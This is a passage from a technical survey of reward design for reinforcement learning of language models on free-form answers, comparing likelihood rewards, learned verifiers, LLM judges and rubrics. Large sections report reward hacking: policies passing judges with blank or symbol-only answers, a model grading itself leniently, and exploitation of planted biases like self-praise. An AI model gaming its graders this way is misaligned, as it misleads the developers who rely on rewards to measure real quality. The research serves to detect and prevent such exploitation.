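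Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference to training length, since the JEPO runs were about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The JEPO runs also used larger models, which could matter just as much, because a stronger model may write outlines that help it more. Comparing the methods by passes through the data also favours JEPO, because JEPO generates several chains of thought for each prompt.

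The supervised term contributed much of the gain. When Tang and colleagues removed it from the 70-billion-parameter run, the model improved more slowly and stopped improving at a worse level. They suggest that a chain of thought for a proof is usually only an outline, so the policy still has to learn to write out the argument. Better reasoning therefore may not explain JEPO's lead over fine-tuning. JEPO trains the policy on each reference after many different chains of thought, and this variety might reduce overfitting even if the chains contain little of use.

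Without the supervised term, JEPO resembles VR-CLI (verifiable rewards through completion likelihood improvement), a 2025 method for writing long stories. VR-CLI rewards a chain of thought for making the text of an existing book more probable, so developers can use unlabelled books as training data. JEPO did poorly on proofs without the supervised term, but the aim may be different for stories. If the goal is a useful plan for the next part of a story, the policy does not need to become better at reproducing the book's sentences.

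### Does the likelihood of one reference measure quality?

Where a program can check the answers, likelihood is often a poor guide to quality. After supervised fine-tuning, the Llama model of Kwiatkowski and colleagues had a perplexity of 2.6 on the MATH answers and solved 14.4% of the problems. After exact-match training, its perplexity was far worse, at 13.9, but it solved 42.7%. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, exact-match training raised perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9 and accuracy from 14.0% to 38.3%.

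Tang and colleagues observed something similar in a 70-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers are harder to check. Training with a symbolic verifier steadily improved accuracy but not the likelihood of the references. They explain that the verifier accepts many forms of an answer, so training can raise the total probability of a correct answer without making the reference more likely. Zhou and colleagues, however, found a correlation of 0.82 between the reference's average probability and MMLU-Pro accuracy during a VeriFree run. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the run trained the policy to raise that probability, and two quantities that both improve over time will correlate.

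Equal perplexity on proofs therefore doesn't mean equally good proofs. Neither Kwiatkowski and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues graded any proofs that their policies wrote. Tang and colleagues considered long answers too hard for even the best models of early 2025 to assess.

The log-probability reward avoids one fault of exact match on free-form text. Suppose 60% of good reference letters use "may" at a certain point and 40% use "can". A policy that always writes "may" earns an average probability reward of 0.60, while one that uses the two words in the same proportions as the references earns only 0.52. With log-probability, the second policy averages −0.67, the best possible value, and the first averages minus infinity because it assigns "can" zero probability. Over many prompts, log-probability therefore favours a policy whose wording is as varied as that of the references. But it also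 favours copying the references' mistakes, and it gives no extra reward for a letter that is better than the reference.

A likelihood reward is also computed on the reference, so it doesn't measure the text that the policy would write on its own. Suppose the policy tends to make a false claim in the second line of a proof. The reward falls a little because the policy gives the correct second line a low probability, but the policy then predicts the third line given the correct second line. When the policy writes the proof itself, the false claim stays in the text and may make everything after it wrong.

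Jiang and colleagues compared rewards for open-ended requests, and their results give some evidence about the quality of the writing itself. The reward based on the policy's own probability of the reference did only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning on the same number of prompts, as the perplexities on proofs and Alpaca would suggest.

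## Can a learned judge replace the rule?

For free-form text, neither string comparison nor the probability of a reference answer accounts for the meaning of what the policy wrote. A second language model can evaluate that meaning, so many developers use one to compute the reward. But developers can't read through a neural network's logic as they can a rule's, so a learned judge may accept bad answers for reasons that nobody foresaw.

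### What each judge receives and returns

| Judge | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based verifier | The prompt, the response or just its final answer, and a reference answer | Correct or incorrect, or a probability that the answer is correct |
| Reward model | The prompt and the whole response | A number with no fixed scale |
| LLM judge without a reference | The prompt, the whole response and instructions for grading | A verdict or a grade, often with reasons |

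A model-based verifier has the narrowest task, because it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that this is usually easier than judging a response without a reference, which can be as hard as finding the first mistake in it.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe how developers usually build a reward model. They take a language model and add a layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number, $r$. They then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$), by minimising

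$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. If two letters score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a rater would prefer the first. Only the difference between scores has meaning, so a score of 2.0 doesn't show that a letter is good. GRPO can still use such scores because it compares only rollouts for the same prompt.

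An LLM judge without a reference is often a general-purpose language model with a grading prompt. The simplest version that Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) describe in *Soft-SVeRL* returns one yes or no for the whole response. They object that this hides which requirements the response missed, a problem that rubric-based judges are meant to solve.

### Comparing meanings instead of strings

Su and colleagues tested model-based verifiers on two large collections of Chinese exam questions, one of school mathematics and one covering at least 48 college subjects, such as medicine, law and economics. The verifier received the question, the last line of the response and the reference answer, and returned a yes or no. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the verifier, the verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa above 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 in the other subjects).

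Running a 72-billion-parameter model for every rollout takes a lot of compute, so Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, RM-7B, to reproduce 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts. They collected the verdicts during a reinforcement-learning run, so the examples included the uneven formatting a policy produces while it is learning.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with either RM-7B or a rule that gave a reward of 1 if the reference text appeared anywhere in the answer. The table shows accuracy for different amounts of training data. Before training, accuracy was 43.4% in mathematics and 15.0% in the college subjects.

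| Training questions | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, RM-7B | College subjects, rule | College subjects, RM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 40,000 | 62.1 | 64.1 | 24.0 | 32.4 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 80,000 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 18.0 | 34.6 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

With the rule, training on more data made the policy worse from the start in the college subjects, and after 60,000 questions in mathematics. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Su and colleagues report as a general finding that rule-based systems can get worse as free-form training data from many subjects increases.

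The experiment supports a narrower claim because the rule it tested, a search for the reference text, is one of the crudest. It rejects every paraphrase and accepts an answer that lists the reference among several wrong ones. More questions also meant longer training, which gives a policy more time to adapt to either fault. The scores don't show which fault caused the decline, or whether a symbolic verifier such as Math-Verify would have prevented it in mathematics.

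The grading may also favour RM-7B, because Su and colleagues scored the test answers with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model whose verdicts RM-7B was trained to reproduce. A policy trained with RM-7B was therefore rewarded by a judge similar to the one that scored its test answers.

The advantage was also smaller in their main comparison, which used 30,000 training questions. With RLOO, one of the three training algorithms they tried, the policy scored 58.5% in mathematics with the rule and 63.0% with RM-7B. In the college subjects, it scored 26.3% with the rule and 28.1% with RM-7B. The policy did much worse when rewarded for word overlap, scoring 44.6% in mathematics and 16.6% in the college subjects, barely above the untrained model. The overlap measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

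RM-7B can also return a probability instead of a verdict, so an answer with a 60% probability of matching gets a reward of 0.6 rather than 1. In the college subjects, this raised accuracy by 3.9 points with one algorithm and 1.9 with another, but made no difference with the third. In mathematics it made little difference, probably because the verifier's probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1.

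### How free are the free-form answers?

The reference answers in the school mathematics set average 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with 1 word in GSM8K and 1.3 in MATH. Many of the school answers include some explanation or answer several sub-questions. But the verifier compares them with only the last line of the response, so the policy gets no reward for explaining its answer well.

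The college questions were originally multiple-choice. Su and colleagues removed the wrong options and kept the text of the right one as the reference. This makes the answers harder to match than a letter from A to D, but each question still has one correct answer that an examiner wrote in advance.

The answers in *General-Reasoner* are shorter still. In one example, the reference is 4.9 J and the response is 4.9 N·m, an equal amount of energy. In another, the reference gives two pressures and the response puts the same two values in a sentence. *General-Reasoner* trains its 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on answers and verdicts from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The verifier receives the question, the reference and the short answer a program extracted from the response. It writes out its reasoning and then decides whether the two answers are equivalent.

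The training reward also shows that the method is meant for short answers. A correct answer earns 1, minus 0.05 for each unit by which its length differs from the reference's, up to a deduction of 0.5. This discourages padding when the reference is a few words long, but it would penalize a good letter for being shorter or longer than the reference letter.

The verifier accepts far more correct answers than a rule built on Math-Verify, but training with it raised scores only modestly. After 120 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro with the verifier and 58.1% with the rule. On the three other measures, the verifier led by 0.4 to 1.5 points. The MMLU-Pro score stopped rising after about 60 steps with the rule but kept improving with the verifier, so a longer run might have widened the gap.

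### A more accurate verifier can train a worse policy

Huang and colleagues found that improving a verifier's accuracy can make it less useful as a reward. Their hybrid verifier uses a small language model to recheck the answers its rule rejects. Fine-tuning this model raised its mean recall on those answers from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

During training, they also had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. For about 450 iterations, the hybrid verifier's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. Then the training reward surged, but GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to submit meaningless answers, such as a single symbol or a long string of random characters, which the fine-tuned model accepted as correct.

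The best checkpoint from this run averaged only 55.6 on the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for the rule alone and 57.3 for the hybrid with the original model. A developer who looked only at the reward would have thought training was going unusually well.

An ordinary accuracy test misses this fault because it uses genuine attempts to solve the problem. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote 13 types of empty or manipulative answer and submitted them to each verifier with 471 problems. The table shows each verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers that the rule had rejected, and the share of problems on which it accepted two of these types.

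| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Accepts symbols alone | Accepts an unsupported claim to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, original | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 21.7% |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| *General-Reasoner*'s verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 5.9% | 22.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The first three verifiers are generative, so they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. xVerify is discriminative and gives its verdict directly. Huang and colleagues suggest that text in the answer can steer a generative verifier's reasoning, whereas a discriminative verifier writes no reasoning to steer. They also think that training only on the verdict teaches a model to ignore style.

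xVerify was also tested in reinforcement learning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout the run, and the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024 without a collapse. The policy trained with the best hybrid verifier that used a generative model had reached 20.4%.

This is good evidence that xVerify is robust, but weaker evidence that its lack of written reasoning is the reason, because xVerify also had different developers and training data. A cleaner test would train two copies of the same model on the same verdicts, one with the reasoning and one without.

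*Generative Verifiers* (2024) reports results that support keeping the reasoning. A model judged several solutions to each GSM8K problem without a reference and picked the best. The paper reports that choosing with a verifier that reasoned first raised the share of solved problems from 73% to 93.4%, and that such verifiers beat models trained only to output a score. The two results are compatible because the 2024 verifier chose among solutions from a fixed model that had never trained against it, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts to the verifier's mistakes.

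### Large judges have the same weakness

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, little more than a phrase announcing a solution, but the judge kept marking them correct.

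They then submitted ten such answers, all punctuation, blanks or opening phrases, to a range of judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on the college questions from Su and colleagues.

| Judge | Average over the ten answers | Highest for any one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| *General-Reasoner*'s verifier | 4.6% | 26.7% |
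| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| RM-7B | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The rates depend heavily on the questions. *General-Reasoner*'s verifier accepted a blank answer on 66.8% of the MATH problems, and RM-7B accepted one on 11.5% of the questions in a general reasoning set. Asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably help and sometimes made the problem worse.

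The result for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that the model accepted answers containing only symbols on just 0.4% of problems. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues gave their general-purpose judges only the answer and the reference, while Zhao and colleagues normally included the question too, and found that leaving it out greatly reduced false acceptances. But a judge needs the question for some comparisons, such as 45° with π/4.

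The high acceptance rates also raise a doubt about the test scores in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the answers. A policy that had learned to submit empty answers could have scored well. This is unlikely for policies trained with RM-7B, which almost never accepted such answers on those questions, but it is harder to rule out for policies that Su and colleagues trained with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct itself.

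Zhao and colleagues fixed the fault by adding training data. They had GPT-4o mini solve 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled these fragments as incorrect. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on the fragments and the 160,000 verdicts that had trained RM-7B. The new verifier accepted almost none of the ten empty answers on any of five datasets. It judged ordinary answers no worse than before, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 against human labels.

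The fragments included none of the ten test answers, so the verifier must have learned something more general than a list of forbidden strings. But most of the test answers, like the fragments, stop before any work begins. Zhao and colleagues note that a policy might instead add misleading text at the end of its reasoning, such as a claim to have checked the result, and they leave that case to future work.

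### Which weakness will a policy find?

A judge with many weaknesses doesn't necessarily ruin a training run. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model in the hybrid verifier accepted answers made up only of symbols on almost a quarter of the problems, yet Huang and colleagues saw no exploitation when they trained with it. They suspected their policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a more specific explanation. GRPO can reinforce an empty answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the share of rollouts in which the policy writes a given pattern, $\hat p$, by the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. With $N$ rollouts per training step, the expected number of rewards that the pattern earns is

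$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

Suppose a training step has 256 rollouts. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of rollouts earns about one. The policy should learn the first pattern sooner, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge when it appears.

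To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against seven judges on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They measured how often each judge accepted 14 patterns. Before this training, they fine-tuned the policy to write the patterns at different rates, which let them vary $\hat p$ without changing the judge. The policy began to exploit a pattern in 12 of 36 main runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that most often fooled the judge was exploited first in only six of those 12 runs.

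In another six runs, Lyu and colleagues taught the policy just two patterns and recorded their prediction before training. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and either the false-positive rate or the policy's habits predicted the other. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against the original 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and the fine-tuned version, and their results also fit what Huang and colleagues saw. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary answers but accepted several of the patterns much more often.

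Problem difficulty also mattered, as the policy never exploited a judge on problems it could usually solve. On those problems, the judges that could be fooled accepted 61% to 67% of rollouts early in training, so a rewarded rollout had an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8. On hard problems, they accepted 19% to 23%, and the advantage was 1.7 to 2.0.

A pattern also has to earn rewards more often than the policy's other rollouts. If $q$ is the share of all rollouts that the judge accepts, the average advantage of a pattern is roughly

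$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For a pattern that fools the judge 60% of the time, this is +0.96 when $q$ is 0.21 and −0.08 when $q$ is 0.64. GRPO therefore reinforces the pattern on hard problems and slightly discourages it on easy ones. Learned judges thus call for particular caution on free-form tasks where the policy rarely does well.

Blocking a known weakness may not help for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, the policy exploited a different one instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

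The study is better evidence of which weakness a policy finds first than of how often policies find one at all. In the main runs, the 14 patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Without that fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses from the starting model contained any of the patterns, and no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. A larger policy might also find a pattern nobody has thought of, and a developer can't measure the exposure of such a pattern.

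### Optimising against a reward model

A judge that scores a whole response can fail more gradually. Its score may keep rising after the quality it should measure has stopped improving or begun to fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard account. In Lyu and colleagues' summary of it, the gap between a learned reward and the true objective grows with the pressure to optimise that reward.

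Selecting harder for a high score can make the outcome worse. Suppose a reward model ranks letters sensibly, except that it gives the highest score to a bad kind of letter that makes up one in 1,000 of the policy's responses. If a developer samples eight letters and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping one of this kind is 0.8%. With 100 letters the chance is 9.5%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because each update makes high-scoring responses more common in the next batch.

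Later experience confirms the risk but does not show a fixed limit on how long such training can last. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only near the end of R1's training because of this risk. However, Yin and colleagues' chat-trained policy was still improving on one conversation test late in its run.

The design of a reward model affects how well it copes with new wording. Besides the usual type with an added scoring layer, Razin and colleagues studied implicit reward models, which score a response by how much more probable it has become under a trained model $\pi$ than under the original, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

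$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a fixed constant. Razin and colleagues trained both types on the same preference data, starting from six language models, and tested them on paraphrased and translated responses. The usual type generally ranked these more accurately. An implicit reward model depends more on the exact tokens, so training it to prefer one response can fail to raise the score of a good paraphrase, or even lower it. Exact match has a more severe form of this problem with free-form text. On mathematics and code, which neither type had seen in training, the implicit type did as well as the usual one or better.

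The same study gives some evidence that a judge can grade work it could not produce. Razin and colleagues trained a small model to recognise whether a route visits every point of a network exactly once and returns to the start. As an implicit reward model, it picked the valid route from a pair 99.3% of the time on new networks, but it generated no valid routes itself. Success on this task is precisely defined, however, and the researchers did not use the judge to train a policy.

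Problems can also arise when the policy judges its own responses. Dash and colleagues trained a model on its own verdicts about whether its responses met the requirements in the prompt. The reward rose, but accuracy on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. The model could raise its reward by judging more leniently instead of writing better responses, and it eventually approved almost everything. Dash and colleagues reduced the effect by continuing to train the model on verdicts known to be right and by penalising it for approving too much.

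### What developers use for each kind of prompt

Rules are worth keeping where they work, partly because they are easier to run than a learned judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, points out that a program always gives the same answer the same score, does so almost instantly, and doesn't require a second model. It advises making a task checkable by a program whenever possible.

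Published training reports mostly describe choosing between rules and learned judges by type of prompt. DeepSeek-R1 and *Tülu 3* used rules for tasks that a program could check, and DeepSeek-R1 added reward models for general requests. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend a rule if its precision and recall are both high, and a hybrid of a rule and a discriminative model if the rule misses too many correct answers.

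Some developers use a learned verifier even in mathematics. Su and colleagues cite the 2025 report on Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as an example of a reward model that compares mathematical answers with a reference. They say that training such a model takes about 800,000 examples. RM-7B needed a fifth as many, but it learned from an existing judge's verdicts, so it could also learn that judge's mistakes.

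DeepSeek has also used V3 itself to judge answers to open-ended questions, with a vote over several verdicts (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two responses, V3 scored 87.0% with one verdict and 89.6% with a majority vote of six. GPT-4o's best version scored 86.7%. But on the hardest conversations, V3 still chose the worse response about 17% of the time after voting. In GRPO, a judge may have to rank eight responses from the same policy, which can be more alike than the pairs in RewardBench.

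A single verdict is even less informative for a long research report, which can be accurate in one part and wrong in another. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to search for sources and cite them in a long answer, therefore gives the judge a separate list of weighted criteria for each question.

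## Can a rubric break a long answer into checkable parts?

A judge that gives a long answer a single grade has to weigh its facts, omissions, tone and length together. A rubric splits this into narrower questions by listing weighted criteria for one prompt, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The judge is still a language model, but checking one criterion, such as whether the answer gives an age range, is much closer to comparing two short answers than to grading a whole answer.

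### Four criteria for one medical question

Suppose a parent asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation that often follows a pull on a young child's arm. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric of 16 criteria for such a question. The table applies shortened versions of four of these criteria to four invented responses. The weights follow *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gives 1.0 to an essential criterion, 0.7 to an important one, 0.3 to an optional one and 0.8 to a pitfall that the response should avoid. Which criterion counts as essential or optional is an assumption for this example.

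| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that it mostly affects children aged 1 to 4 | 1.0 | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| Says that it is much rarer after age 5 | 0.7 | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| Links the risk to loose ligaments | 0.3 | Not met | Met | Met | Met |
| Leaves out unrelated details of treatment | 0.8 | Met | Not met | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
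| Advantage in GRPO | | +0.62 | −0.16 | −1.55 | +1.09 |

The reward is the weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 2.8, so response A earns 2.5/2.8 ≈ 0.89. Gunjal and colleagues point out that exact match is the special case with a single criterion. It allows only two rewards, while these four criteria allow 14, so a group of rollouts is much less likely to tie.

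Some rubrics describe faults and give them negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, handle both kinds of criteria with one formula, which adds a fault's weight to the score when the response avoids the fault:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j c_j+\sum_{w_j<0}|w_j|(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Rewording "includes unrelated details of treatment" as "leaves out unrelated details of treatment" has the same effect.

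Suppose response D also falsely tells the parent that the injury never happens twice to the same child. No criterion covers this claim, so D still gets full marks and the largest advantage in the group. The rubric is at fault, because even a perfect judge would give D the same score.

Response C's reward could be wrong because of the judge instead. C says only that toddlers have loose ligaments, but a lenient judge might infer the age range from the word "toddlers". That would raise C's reward from 0.39 to 0.75, above that of B, which states the ages.

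### What a rubric adds to a plain grade

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers. Guided by the reference answers, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 rollouts per prompt and using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

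The paper compares two ways of using a rubric. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion and a program applies the formula. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one grade from 1 to 10. The table gives results from the 2025 version of the paper, with rubrics written by GPT-4o. The test used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote rubrics.

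| Reward in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.18 | 30.30 |
| One grade, judge sees only the prompt and response | 24.89 | 34.09 |
| One grade, judge also sees the reference answer | 31.55 | 37.75 |
| Weighted sum, same generic criteria for every prompt | 24.72 | 34.85 |
| Weighted sum, rubric for each prompt | 29.79 | 30.30 |
| One grade, judge also sees the rubric for the prompt | 31.94 | 36.62 |

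The best rubric reward beat the plain grade by a relative 28% on HealthBench. The conference version of *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over judges that grade directly.

The 2025 table suggests that much of the gain came from the reference answers. A policy trained with a judge that had the reference but no rubric scored only 0.4 points lower on HealthBench. Generic criteria, which contain nothing from the reference, did no better than the plain grade. Grading the parts separately and taking a weighted sum did worse than a single grade from a judge that had the rubric, and reached only 25.59 with o3-mini's rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, standard deviations over four test runs were mostly between 1 and 5 points, so the ranking of methods there is uncertain.

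Rubrics still have advantages over a reference answer. People can read and correct them, and they help small models judge responses. Gunjal and colleagues had models of different sizes rate pairs of responses in which one response had been deliberately made worse. With a rubric, the models more often gave the better response the higher rating, and the smallest models improved the most.

The details of the rubrics mattered less. In a separate experiment with the implicit version, the full rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 37.2, compared with 37.6 without weights and 38.4 without the pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfall criteria are hard for a language model to write because it has to predict the policy's mistakes.

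*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses a checklist for each instruction as the reward. The claim in its title doesn't hold for every setup, since a judge with a rubric did slightly worse than a reward model in Jiang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-3B.

### When the judge marks too generously

Mahmoud and colleagues, a Scale AI team that includes Gunjal, examined how much of a rise in rubric reward reflects better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with either a weak or a strong judge supplying the rewards. The weak judge was GPT-4o mini, which also supplied the rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded answers on the same criteria but was not used in training.

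On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. Most errors by GPT-4o mini, the weak judge, favoured the policy. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

During training, Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated the policy every 25 steps on 300 test prompts per subject. They looked only at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one, and calculated what share of this new credit all three panel members rejected:

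$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

$N$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weak judge on the medical prompts, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

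Part of the increase could come from how the rate is calculated. Once a policy reliably meets a criterion, that criterion no longer counts as new. Late in training, when real progress has slowed, the judge's random errors can therefore make up a larger share of the new credit, even if the policy has learned no new trick.

Other measurements show that the problem is real, though. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and fell to 27.7 by step 450. (The paper says the run lost 25% of its gain, but its table implies 19%.) With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 and was still 31.6 at step 450. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy early on, and most of the harm came from continuing for too long.

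The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's marks with those of medical and science experts, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the 15% to 21% may be mistakes by the panel. How much exploitation remains with a strong judge is therefore less certain than the finding that a weak judge makes it worse.

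Mahmoud and colleagues also used language models to sort 53,447 rejected credits by cause. In 36.0% of them, the response met only part of a criterion, for example by giving an age range but not the peak age that the criterion also required. In another 34.6%, the judge credited something the response had only implied or hadn't supported, as with the toddlers in response C. The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, in which the response mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

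Judges that compare final answers have accepted single symbols as correct. When a rubric gives undeserved credit, the response looks like an ordinary attempt, so a developer is less likely to notice the error.

### Biases planted on purpose

In an ordinary training run, a judge's biases act together and nobody knows the true quality of a response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias at a time. One judge scored each response with the rubric, and a second looked for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward was

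$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+\alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature. In the main runs, $\alpha$ was 0.5. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with four such biases on two datasets, and the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which exploitation began, meaning that the two rewards had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

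| Feature that earns the bonus | Instruction following | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | Not exploited |

When the policy began exploiting a feature depended on how that feature related to quality in the first 60 steps. Self-praise was less common in good responses than in bad ones (odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57), and the policy exploited it late. The words and blessings that it exploited early were about equally common in both (odds ratios between 0.91 and 1.09). If good responses already tend to contain a feature, training on quality makes the feature more common, and the policy then earns the bonus more often. Wang and colleagues think the policy missed two of the biases because it rarely wrote those features. Lyu and colleagues found that a policy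 first exploits patterns that it already writes fairly often and that also fool the judge.

Exploiting the planted bias reduced the policy's improvement but did not always eliminate it. In medicine, training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. The policy that learned to use particular words reached 44.4, and the one that learned to use blessings reached 43.2, both above the starting score. Because the researchers set the size of the bonus, the experiment shows how exploitation develops but not how often real judges have biases this strong.

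### When correct marks favour a worse answer

Response D would get full marks from a perfect judge despite its false claim. To measure this kind of failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the policy trained on medical prompts using the strong judge. The three panel models judged 500 pairs of responses with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Excluding prompts where either comparison ended in a tie, the figures are 86.3% and 82.2%.

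Without the rubric, the judges also scored each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

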